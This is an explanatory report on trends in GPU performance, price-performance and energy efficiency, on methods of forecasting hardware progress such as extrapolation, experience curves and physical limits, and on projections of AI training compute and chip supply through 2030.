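Speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need, grew by 40 percent a year on GPUs with many 64-bit units and by 20 percent a year on GPUs with few. Nvidia has been giving chip space once used for 64-bit units to AI. Its 2025 chip, the B300, has so few of these units that AMD's best chip of that year is 63 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic.

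The 16-bit speed of each year's best GPU rose by 69 percent a year, slightly faster than that of the whole range. But its price rose by 23 percent a year, so its speed per dollar improved slightly more slowly than the whole range's. Its power use rose by 9 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare its speed gains with those of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, which improved a little faster and did not become steadily more expensive.

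Price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic follows from the growth rates of speed and price. Speed grew by 51.4 percent a year and launch prices by 14.8 percent, so

1.514 ÷ 1.148 = 1.319

or about 32 percent a year, a doubling every two and a half years. The study's direct estimate is 31.3 percent, because it uses only the GPUs with known prices, while the speed trend uses all 102. Both figures are in current dollars. With general inflation of about 2.5 percent a year, the gain in real terms would be about 35 percent.

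Two other groups obtained similar results from different hardware. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the research organisation Epoch AI found that speed per dollar grew by 30 percent a year across 170 devices, including some from other manufacturers. A team of economists led by Martin Baily found that the price of a unit of speed fell by 24 percent a year, so speed per dollar rose by 32 percent (1 ÷ 0.76). The agreement is partly accidental, because Epoch and Baily's team both found much slower growth in speed, and Baily's team found almost no change in prices.

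Launch prices are uncertain, since Nvidia rarely publishes them and large customers negotiate their own. Some of the gain in the 32-bit figures also comes from lower precision. From 2020 the study counts a Tensor Core format called TF32, which takes up 32 bits in memory but rounds each number to about the precision of a 16-bit one before multiplying. Nvidia's A100, released that year, runs eight times as fast in TF32 as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so programs that need full precision have gained much less than 51 percent a year.

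A single growth rate for 18 years also can't show whether progress has slowed recently. The speed of the fastest GPUs rose from 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2020 to 2,250 trillion in 2024, or 64 percent a year. The B300 of 2025 improves on its predecessor, the B200, in 4-bit arithmetic and memory, but its 16-bit speed is the same. The study's figures imply a price of about $55,000 for the B300, compared with $45,000 for the B200, so a buyer who needs 16-bit arithmetic got less for each dollar. One flat year is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

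Growth in energy efficiency has slowed more clearly. For the best GPU of each year, 16-bit speed per watt grew by 55 percent a year over the whole period, with a large jump when Tensor Cores arrived. Between 2020 and 2025 it grew by about 21 percent a year, as rated power rose from 400 to 1,100 watts.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's first data-centre GPU, in 2007, could do about 4.5 operations for every byte it fetched from memory, and the B300 can do about 290. A program that does fewer than that leaves the B300's arithmetic units partly idle, because memory bandwidth, which grows by 23 percent a year, limits its speed.

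### Where the gains come from

Nvidia's specifications show what produced the gains in its recent flagship chips. The A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, the H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on 814, and the B200 of 2024 has 208 billion on two joined chips of about that size. Speed is the product of transistor density, silicon area and the number of operations each transistor contributes per second:

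| Multiplied by | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors (density) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| More silicon (area) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Design and clock speed (operations per transistor) | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| **16-bit speed** | **3.2** | **2.3** | **7.2** |
| Shorter numbers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Speed in the shortest floating-point format** | **6.3** | **4.5** | **29** |

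From the A100 to the H100, Nvidia used a denser node, doubled the work each processing block does per clock cycle and raised the clock speed by 30 percent. Density rose 1.5-fold, less than TSMC's figure of 1.84, as expected for a chip with a lot of memory. From the H100 to the B200, most of the gain in 16-bit speed came from a second piece of silicon. If the 29-fold total gain is measured in doublings, smaller transistors, more silicon and better design each account for about a fifth of it, and shorter numbers account for the other two-fifths.

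The same 7.2-fold gain is also the product of a 2.5-fold rise in rated power, from 400 to 1,000 watts, and a 2.9-fold rise in operations per watt. The table does not list power separately because the extra silicon and the faster clock are what use it. Since Dennard scaling ended, part of each increase in speed has required more electricity and cooling.

The number of transistors in Nvidia's best GPU grew by 40 percent a year between 2020 and 2024, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, but the number on each piece of silicon grew by only about 18 percent a year. A lithography machine can't print a chip much larger than 800 square millimetres in one exposure, so Nvidia has to join several chips to make a larger GPU. TSMC's largest packages in production have 5.5 times the area of one exposure. For 2028 it plans packages with 14 times the area of one exposure, holding about ten large processors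 and 20 stacks of HBM. Package area would then grow much faster than density, but each package would use more wafers and more power, and its transistors would not necessarily be cheaper.

### Why Huang's law is steeper

Nvidia claims that AI computing power rose 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138 percent a year, a trend known as Huang's law after the company's chief executive. Nvidia compares the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on sparse data.

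About three of the ten doublings come from these changes of format. Going from 16 bits to 4 quadruples the figure, and counting sparse data doubles it. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year. That exceeds the 62 percent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed, because Huang's comparison starts just before Tensor Cores arrived and includes only five flagship designs.

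Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave a similar explanation in 2023 for a 1,000-fold gain over about ten years. He attributed 16-fold to shorter numbers, 12.5-fold to instructions that do more work at once, 2-fold to sparsity and only 2.5-fold to better manufacturing. The gains from shorter numbers are useful when an AI model works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but they can't continue for long because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching 1. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore consider Huang's law a poor guide to future progress.

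### Current rates compared

The table counts growth as exponential if it continues at a roughly constant percentage each year.

| Quantity | Past rate per year | Latest rate per year | Still exponential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density | 44%, 2015–18 | 10%, 2023–25; about 6% planned to 2028 | No, each node adds less |
| SRAM density | 37% for the cell, 2015–18 | 3.5%, 2020–25 | No |
| Price per logic transistor | Cost fell 21–30% in Flamm's model of three-year nodes | Fell about 1%, 2018–25, on estimated wafer prices | No |
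| Transistors per device | About 41% since 1971 | 40%, Nvidia's best GPUs, 2020–24 | Yes, by joining chips |
| DRAM density | 58% at its fastest | About 7% over the last decade | Only at a much lower rate |
| DRAM price per bit | Fell 30%, 1974–95 | Rising steeply in early 2026 | No |
| GPU speed, 16-bit | 62%, average for 2007–25 | 48%, best GPUs, 2020–25 | Yes, though flat in 2025 |
| GPU speed per watt, 16-bit | 55%, best GPUs, 2007–25 | 21%, best GPUs, 2020–25 | Slowing |
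| GPU memory bandwidth | 23%, average for 2007–25 | 30%, best GPUs, 2020–25 | Yes |
| GPU price-performance, 32-bit | | 31–32%, average for 2007–25 | Yes on average, with help from lower precision |

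## How are hardware trends forecast, and how accurate are the methods?

The simplest way to forecast a hardware trend is to assume that it will continue at its past rate. In tests on dozens of technologies, this has worked almost as well as formulas that also use production data. It can still fail badly for a single technology, as it would have for transistor prices after 2018. Forecasters can also calculate physical limits, ask experts, or use wartime records to separate the effect of production from the effect of time. Each method makes a different assumption about whether people will keep investing.

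### Extending the trend in time

A trend line by itself gives no idea of how wrong the forecast might be. To estimate the likely error, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the unit cost in year t, and μ is the drift, or the average change per year. The last term, n(t), is a random shock whose typical size is its standard deviation, K. In this model, a random walk, shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes memory 20 percent more expensive than the trend implies, the forecast starts from the latest price and keeps the extra 20 percent, whereas a forecaster who fits a line through past prices expects the price to return to it.

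To forecast τ years ahead, one multiplies the estimated drift by τ and adds it to the latest value of y. The forecast can be wrong because of new shocks or because the drift was misjudged. Each future year adds a shock with variance K², so τ years add τK². The drift is an average of m past yearly changes, so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this variance by τ². Together these give

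variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With long records and short horizons, most of the error comes from new shocks. When the forecast horizon τ equals the record length m, both sources contribute equally.

Farmer and Lafond found that real errors were larger than this formula implies. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks add up instead of partly cancelling. Farmer and Lafond describe this with a parameter θ, which is 0 if shocks are independent. With a long record, the correlation multiplies the variance of long-horizon forecast errors by about (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²). Their preferred value of θ, 0.63, nearly doubles the variance.

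Their estimates for two kinds of hardware can be used to make a ten-year forecast:

| | Transistors | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 38 | 37 |
| Drift (μ) | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Standard deviation of shocks (K) | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Median fall in cost over ten years | 148-fold | 90-fold |
| 95% range, independent shocks | 28- to 790-fold | 6- to 1,300-fold |
| 95% range, θ = 0.63 | 16- to 1,400-fold | 2.5- to 3,200-fold |

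A drift of −0.50 means cost falls by 39 percent a year, since e^(−0.5) is about 0.61. The ends of the 95 percent range for transistors differ by a factor of about 90, even with nearly four decades of data on one of the steadiest trends in technology.

Across the technologies in the study, costs that fall faster also fluctuate more. A technology improving as fast as transistors would typically have a K, the measure of this fluctuation, of about 0.40, so the transistor's 0.24 is unusually low. Industry planning might have made the transistor trend steadier, but DRAM makers followed the same roadmaps, and DRAM's K is close to what its rate of improvement would predict.

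### How well has extrapolation worked?

Farmer and Lafond tested their model by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, televisions and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using six consecutive years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with how far ahead they forecast, as the model predicts. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the data there are sparse.

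The test somewhat favored the method. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, but forecasters at the time could not have known which technologies would improve. They also chose 0.63 for θ because it matched the forecast errors. The average estimated from the separate cost records is only about 0.25, which their test rejects. Still, 0.63 fit the errors at nearly all 20 horizons, which was not guaranteed for a single value.

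The model does poorly on recent transistor prices. Based on the estimated wafer prices used earlier, the price per logic transistor at TSMC fell by only about 9 percent between 2018 and 2025, or 1.4-fold after adjusting for general inflation. Using the drift and volatility in the table, a forecaster in 2018 would have expected a 33-fold fall by 2025, with a 95 percent range of about 5- to 200-fold. The model puts the chance of a fall as small as the actual one at less than one in a thousand. The comparison isn't exact, because the older data probably cover all kinds of chips, but the difference is far too large for that to explain.

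A forecaster who updated the drift with newer data would have done better, but still not well. The estimated drift is the last value of y minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. The values in between don't affect the estimate, so a trend that has slowed gives the same forecast as a steady one with the same endpoints. For example, TSMC's logic density rose about 10.6-fold from 2015 to 2025, an average of 27 percent a year. At that rate, density would double by 2028, but TSMC plans a total increase of only a little over 20 percent in those three years.

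Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but find that, across many technologies, breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This supports using their error ranges when nothing else is known about a technology, but by 2018 people knew a good deal about why transistors were getting harder to make cheaply.

This method's only input is time, but the past rate of change reflects the investment that produced it. Research effort on chips grew by almost 7 percent a year, so a forecaster who extends the cost trend implicitly assumes that such growth will continue. In the model of research effort described earlier, ten years without growth in effort would leave transistor counts at a little under half their trend level. If costs missed their trend by the same factor, they would still be well inside the 95 percent range. Costs could therefore stay within that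 range for a decade after effort stopped growing, so a forecast that holds that long does not show that investment was unimportant.

### Experience curves

Experience curves, such as the one that Goldberg and colleagues estimated for foundries, link cost to production instead of time. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed in 1936 that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built:

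cost = B × Z^(−w)

In Wright's law, Z is cumulative production, B is a constant, and w measures how quickly cost falls as Z grows. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so when w is 0.32, cost falls by about 20 percent per doubling.

Wright's law and a trend in time look like rival explanations. In one, progress depends on what people do, and in the other it simply arrives. But suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that Z = Z₀ × e^(g×t). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

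cost = B × Z₀^(−w) × e^(−w×g×t)

Cost then falls exponentially over time at the rate w × g. A forecaster can't tell from the record of costs and production alone whether cost depends on production or on the passage of time. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. They found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. When they divided the rate of cost decline by the growth rate of cumulative production, the result was close to the Wright's law exponent, w, that they had measured directly.

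They also used hindcasting to compare six formulas:

| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best |
| Wright, with a delay | Cumulative production one year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
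| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

"Moore" here means any exponential fall in cost over time. The technology being forecast mattered much more than the formula used, because the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that when one of the two laws is far off, the other is usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

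The narrow advantage of Wright's law is also less useful for real forecasting than for testing formulas on old data. In the hindcasts, Nagy and colleagues could use actual later production, but someone making a forecast today would first have to predict production, and any error in that prediction would carry into the result. As Farmer and Lafond note, the comparison also used fitted trend lines, which predict less accurately at short range than a random walk that starts from the latest price.

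The choice of law matters a great deal, however, if the growth of production changes. Suppose cost has been falling by 40 percent a year while cumulative production doubled every year. The table shows the cost ten years later as a share of today's cost:

| Over the next ten years | Trend in time | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production doubles every year | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Cumulative production doubles every two years | 0.6% | 8% |
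| Annual production stays at this year's level | 0.6% | 27% |

In the last row, past production is about twice this year's output. Ten more years at the same level would raise the total from 2 to 12 times this year's output, which is only 2.6 doublings. Under Wright's law, a stagnant market would therefore nearly stop progress in the long run, while a government or company could speed it up by buying more of the product. If progress followed a trend in time instead, neither stagnation nor extra purchases would change its rate.

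Wright's law uses cumulative production as a proxy for all the effort put into a product, including research. A forecaster who uses it assumes that effort will keep pace with output and that no knowledge is lost. These are strong assumptions for chips, because a company can increase output on an old node for years without learning how to make the next one.

### What wartime production can show

The economist William Nordhaus put production and time into one formula, which is the natural way to try to separate their effects. In the test of 62 technologies, this formula fitted past data well but gave poor forecasts. When production grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative production rises almost linearly with time, so the data contain almost no information about how much each factor contributed.

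Cause and effect can also run the other way, because cheaper products sell better. Suppose costs fall at a rate a for reasons unrelated to production, and demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price. Let b be the true effect of experience, and let ε be the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. In Nordhaus's analysis, someone who fits Wright's law to the result will measure

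w = (a + b × d) ÷ (d + a × ε)

If experience has no effect, b is 0. But if a and d are both 10 percent a year and ε is 1, the measured w is still 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. Cost then appears to fall 29 percent with every doubling of production, even though production caused none of the fall.

To avoid these problems, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). The armed forces ordered weapons because they needed them in battle, so falling costs had little influence on total demand. Production also rose steeply and then levelled off or fell, which helped separate the effect of production from the effect of time. Ford, for example, began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per vehicle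 kept falling.

The researchers assembled three sets of data: 152 monthly records of labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, mostly from aircraft factories; the unit costs of more than 500 military products at two dates each; and price indices for military contracts. They related each monthly change in cost to the growth in cumulative production plus a constant, which represents any steady improvement that would have occurred without that growth.

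| | Labour per unit | Unit costs | Contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall per month | 6.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Share credited to production | 67% | 40% | 46% |
| Share credited to time | 33% | 60% | 54% |
| Fall per doubling of production, ignoring time | 16% | 7% | 12% |
| Fall per doubling, allowing for time | 14% | 4% | 7% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that production and time mattered about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also reports roughly similar contributions from the two. The last two rows show that a simple experience curve overstates production's effect, by nearly a factor of two in the cost and price data.

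The split is approximate because it depends on how much experience factories had before the records begin, although under plausible assumptions the share credited to time stays below about 70 percent. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of production disappears if the model includes a separate time trend for each branch of the army supply system. Products also differed widely, so an average from the war can't predict how a particular product will respond to larger orders.

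This is the best evidence here that spending on a product can lower its cost, since the orders came first and didn't depend on falling costs. But the half credited to time may also have depended on investment, because it includes improvements that spread from other industries, and the government was also paying for much wartime research. The researchers had no monthly data on research for each product, so they could not measure its effect separately. The share credited to production is therefore not the same as the share due to investment.

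If annual production in the earlier example stayed at its current level for ten years, an equal split would imply that cost falls to about 4 percent of today's, compared with 0.6 percent under a pure time trend and 27 percent under Wright's law. This is only a rough guide for chips, because wartime factories mostly built large numbers of a fixed design for a few years, whereas chip makers have to develop a new process every few years to stay on their trend.

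### Physical limits

None of these statistical methods can show where a trend has to stop. Physics can, at least in principle. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. No amount of investment can lower this bound for a computer that erases bits at that temperature.

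The Landauer bound is so far from present practice that it is of little use for forecasting. Nvidia's B200 uses 1,000 watts to perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is about 150 million times the bound. At the recent improvement rate of 21 percent a year, closing the gap would take about a century.

Much of the gap cannot be closed, however. A 16-bit operation erases many bits, and if it erases a thousand, the gap per bit is 150,000-fold. A switch working at the Landauer bound would also be useless, because heat would flip it about half the time. The chance of such an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the switching energy, so an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ requires about 50 times the bound. That reduces the gap to about 3,000-fold, before counting the energy needed to send signals along wires.

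In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made a more careful estimate for CMOS, the standard way of building circuits from two complementary types of MOSFET. They added up the energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires, plus the energy lost to leakage, and concluded that CMOS processors could become roughly 200 times as efficient as those of the time. The result depends on uncertain assumptions about future circuits, and a different kind of switch could avoid some of the limits.

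To predict when efficiency will reach a limit, even one known exactly, a forecaster has to extend a trend and therefore assume that investment will continue. If efficiency improved by 55 percent a year, the long-run average for Nvidia's best GPUs, a 200-fold gain would take 12 years, until the mid-2030s. At 21 percent a year, it would take 28 years, until the early 2050s. Companies may also stop investing well before they reach the limit, because the last improvements are likely to be the most expensive.

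### Failed predictions of the end

People have been predicting the end of chip scaling for almost as long as chips have existed. Khan describes repeated warnings in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, while manufacturers kept increasing density. The most generous estimate in the RCA calculation of 1962 was a further fivefold reduction in size, which would have stopped line widths at about 5 micrometres, but manufacturers had reached 0.5 micrometres by 1992.

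Such calculations often failed because engineers later changed something the calculations had held fixed, such as the gate insulator's material. But no new material could remove the 60-millivolt limit that stopped voltage from falling.

Many failed warnings are weaker evidence for continued progress than they seem, because a trend can end only once. If people predict its end every few years, nearly all of them will be wrong even if the last one is right. Khan also describes a new round of warnings that began in the early 2000s, after which materials limits started to change the nature of progress. Density kept rising, so predictions of a complete stop were wrong, but the later slowdown in density and cost improvements is closer to those predictions than to the old trend.

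Experts who expected progress to continue have a mixed record too. Manufacturers reached new nodes earlier than the roadmaps forecast, but clock speeds fell far short of the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond warn that experts may share the same information, copy one another or have an interest in the outcome. They cite American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power, which were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts also often leave their assumptions about investment unstated, and the people who write roadmaps hope to influence the investment they forecast.

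But experts can know why a trend is about to change, which past costs alone don't show. In 2001 clock speeds showed no sign of stalling, but the engineers who calculated how hot future processors would run had good reason to doubt that the trend would continue. Farmer and Lafond recommend using statistical forecasts alongside expert judgement, not as a replacement for it. For chips, experts are most useful when they can name the physical quantity that will stop improving and explain why more money would not help.

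## How is future computing power for AI forecast?

Computing power for AI depends on how many chips companies buy and how good those chips are, so forecasters have to predict both spending and technology. Some extend past growth, while others estimate how many chips suppliers can make or how long data centres take to build. Where data exist, computing power had grown faster by late 2026 than most of these forecasts implied.

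### How much of the growth is bought?

The number of operations that go into training an AI model, its training compute, is a product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed used × running time

In March 2025, the AI company xAI had 200,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus data centre, each capable of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Together they could perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, but if these averaged 40 percent of that speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 72 days (6.2 million seconds). The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about that many.

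Two of these factors can't grow for long. The share of speed used can't exceed 100 percent. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year, but runs much longer than a year are unlikely, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. At that growth rate, a 100-day run would reach a year in about four years. After that, growth has to come from more chips or faster ones.

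For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They estimated growth rates from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold |
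| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9-fold |
| Speed per dollar (2.5 ÷ 1.9) | 1.3-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold |
| Speed per watt | 1.34-fold |

Growth in speed equals growth in the number of chips times growth in speed per chip (1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.5). It also equals growth in cost times growth in speed per dollar, or growth in power times growth in speed per watt. The figures for power and speed per watt multiply to 2.7, but Pilz and colleagues also give a doubling time of 13 months for power. That is 1.9-fold growth a year, which makes the product 2.5.

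Measured in doublings, half of the growth in computing power comes from more chips and half from faster chips. But the cost per chip also rose by about 19 percent a year, because hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year and the number of chips 1.6-fold. Higher spending therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the growth, and better price-performance for 30 percent. Using electrical power instead of cost gives nearly the same split.

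For a single training run, the share of growth that comes from higher spending may be larger, because using a machine for longer also costs money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute grows 5-fold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. Operations per dollar therefore grow 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for 22 percent of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. Pilz and colleagues cite older estimates of 4.2-fold for compute and 2.4-fold for costs including researchers' pay, which raise that share to 39 percent. On these figures, higher spending accounts for between three-fifths and four-fifths of the growth.

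The cost data are rough. Pilz and colleagues expect 90 percent of their estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost, and their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Comparing individual machines can also give a very different split. Summit, the US government machine that led in early 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, 35 times as much, and was a little over 50 times as fast. By that comparison, higher spending accounts for about 90 percent of the growth. But Summit was a public project, and Pilz and colleagues note that such projects often get bigger discounts.

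### Extending the trend in training compute

Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to its estimates of the training compute of leading language models. Since 2020, training compute has grown about 5-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval: 4-fold to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months.

Five more years of 5-fold annual growth, starting from Grok 4, would lead to a training run of about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations around 2030. The ends of the interval for the growth rate give 5 × 10²⁹ and 4 × 10³⁰. This range reflects only uncertainty about the past growth rate, not the possibility that the rate will change. The result also depends on the period used to estimate the rate. Pilz and colleagues cite a rate of 4.2-fold per year for 2018 to 2024, which would give less than half as many operations by 2030.

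It is hard to say whether the trend has continued, because companies publish little about their largest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data are limited after early 2025. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for more efficient chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year. That is close to the trend, but the figure includes computing used for experiments and for serving users.

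The computing power used for a single training run can also grow faster than supercomputers do for a while. From 2019 to 2025, companies' largest supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as their largest training runs required. A company could therefore train a much bigger model by taking capacity from other work, until the training run used all the available capacity.

The leading AI companies face a similar limit in the world's supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20 percent, and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would rise by a third each year and pass 80 percent within five years. After that, they couldn't grow much faster than the world total, so the two trends couldn't both continue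 far into the 2030s.

### Adding up what suppliers can provide

Forecasters can also estimate how much suppliers could provide of each input, since the scarcest input limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) did this for inputs including chips and data.

Each limit depends on several uncertain quantities, such as how fast chip production will grow and what share of the chips one company will get. In a simulation, a computer draws a value for each quantity from its plausible range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the product of three quantities that are each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction is uncertain by a factor of about 7 instead of 27.

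Forecasters usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimated that a training run in 2030 could use 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, enough for 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations. Its central estimate was 9 × 10²⁹ operations, somewhat fewer than if the trend of 5-fold growth a year continued. It also estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of text, that this amount would grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio might triple the data available for training.

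By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents for all uses, three times the total a year earlier. The study's low estimate for one training run in 2030 is also about 20 million. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, as they have recently, the total sold will reach about 870 million by the start of 2030, or about 180 million if sales grow only 1.5-fold each year. A company with 15 percent of the total would have about 130 million in the first case and 27 million in the second.

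The study's central estimate requires roughly 100 million chips, so a company could reach it only if chip sales keep growing at close to their recent rate and the company devotes most of its chips to one training run. The low estimate looks much easier to reach. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, concluded that the industry could probably overcome each of the bottlenecks examined.

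This method requires forecasters to identify the scarcest input correctly, and that input can change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and HBM, not the processors themselves, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Other forecasters expect EUV machines to become the main limit.

### Projecting chip production and spending

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its *Compute Forecast* models bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. This projection doesn't depend on the scenario's more controversial predictions about what AI systems will be able to do.

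At that rate, the stock would have been 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 34 million at the end of September 2026. Chip makers had actually sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. The evidence for 2026 is only indirect. A headline in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* from November 2026 reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Chip makers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025, so the same growth would put the total at about 42 million a year later, about a quarter more than the forecast 34 million. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI counts chips sold, some of which were not yet running, and the two groups may convert chips to H100-equivalents differently.

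Spending data can be used to check such projections. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has grown by about 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, which matches the measured annual growth in the computing power sold each quarter. Higher spending therefore accounted for a little under 60 percent of recent growth worldwide. That share is smaller than for the leading supercomputers, partly because Nvidia's new Blackwell chips greatly improved price-performance during the period the estimate covers.

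Measured growth rates also depend on the starting date. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That period includes 2023, when new capacity grew about 6-fold after the release of ChatGPT. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

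Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the AI 2027 projection, expects a much sharper slowdown. It puts growth in the world's AI computing power at 3.4-fold a year in the past, 2.2-fold now and only 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because it expects a shortage of EUV machines. The forecast may be right about the early 2030s, but its estimate of current growth is lower than Epoch AI's data suggest.

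### Reasoning from lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that growth in computing power for AI would slow because bigger projects take longer. Investors don't know how much a thousandfold increase in computing power would earn, so they won't pay for it all at once. They prefer to pay for a smaller increase and decide whether to continue after the company has released a product. Longer projects delay each of these decisions.

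| What a company has to do | Investment in computing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

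Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

A simple calculation gives about the same delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 steps of 2.2-fold growth, and each step adds 0.34 years to the lead time. If every step takes longer by the whole increase so far, the total delay is about

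0.34 × 5.3² ÷ 2 = 4.8 years

The delay depends heavily on how much longer each project takes. Epoch AI thought it plausible that a tenfold increase would add only four months, which in this calculation would cut the delay to about a year and a half. Companies can also build much faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

No such slowdown was visible by late 2026. The estimates of building time were reasonable, since gigawatt data centres take about two years to build. But OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure and well above the 2.2-fold growth that longer lead times were supposed to reduce. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown 4-fold a year. The expected date of at least one large project also seems to have moved earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion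 data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but by 2026 it expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different phases of construction.

Investors evidently did not wait for the results of one project before paying for the next. The argument may still apply later, because building new fabs causes the longest delays, and in the table new fabs become necessary only at about $300 billion.

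### Forecasts and outcomes

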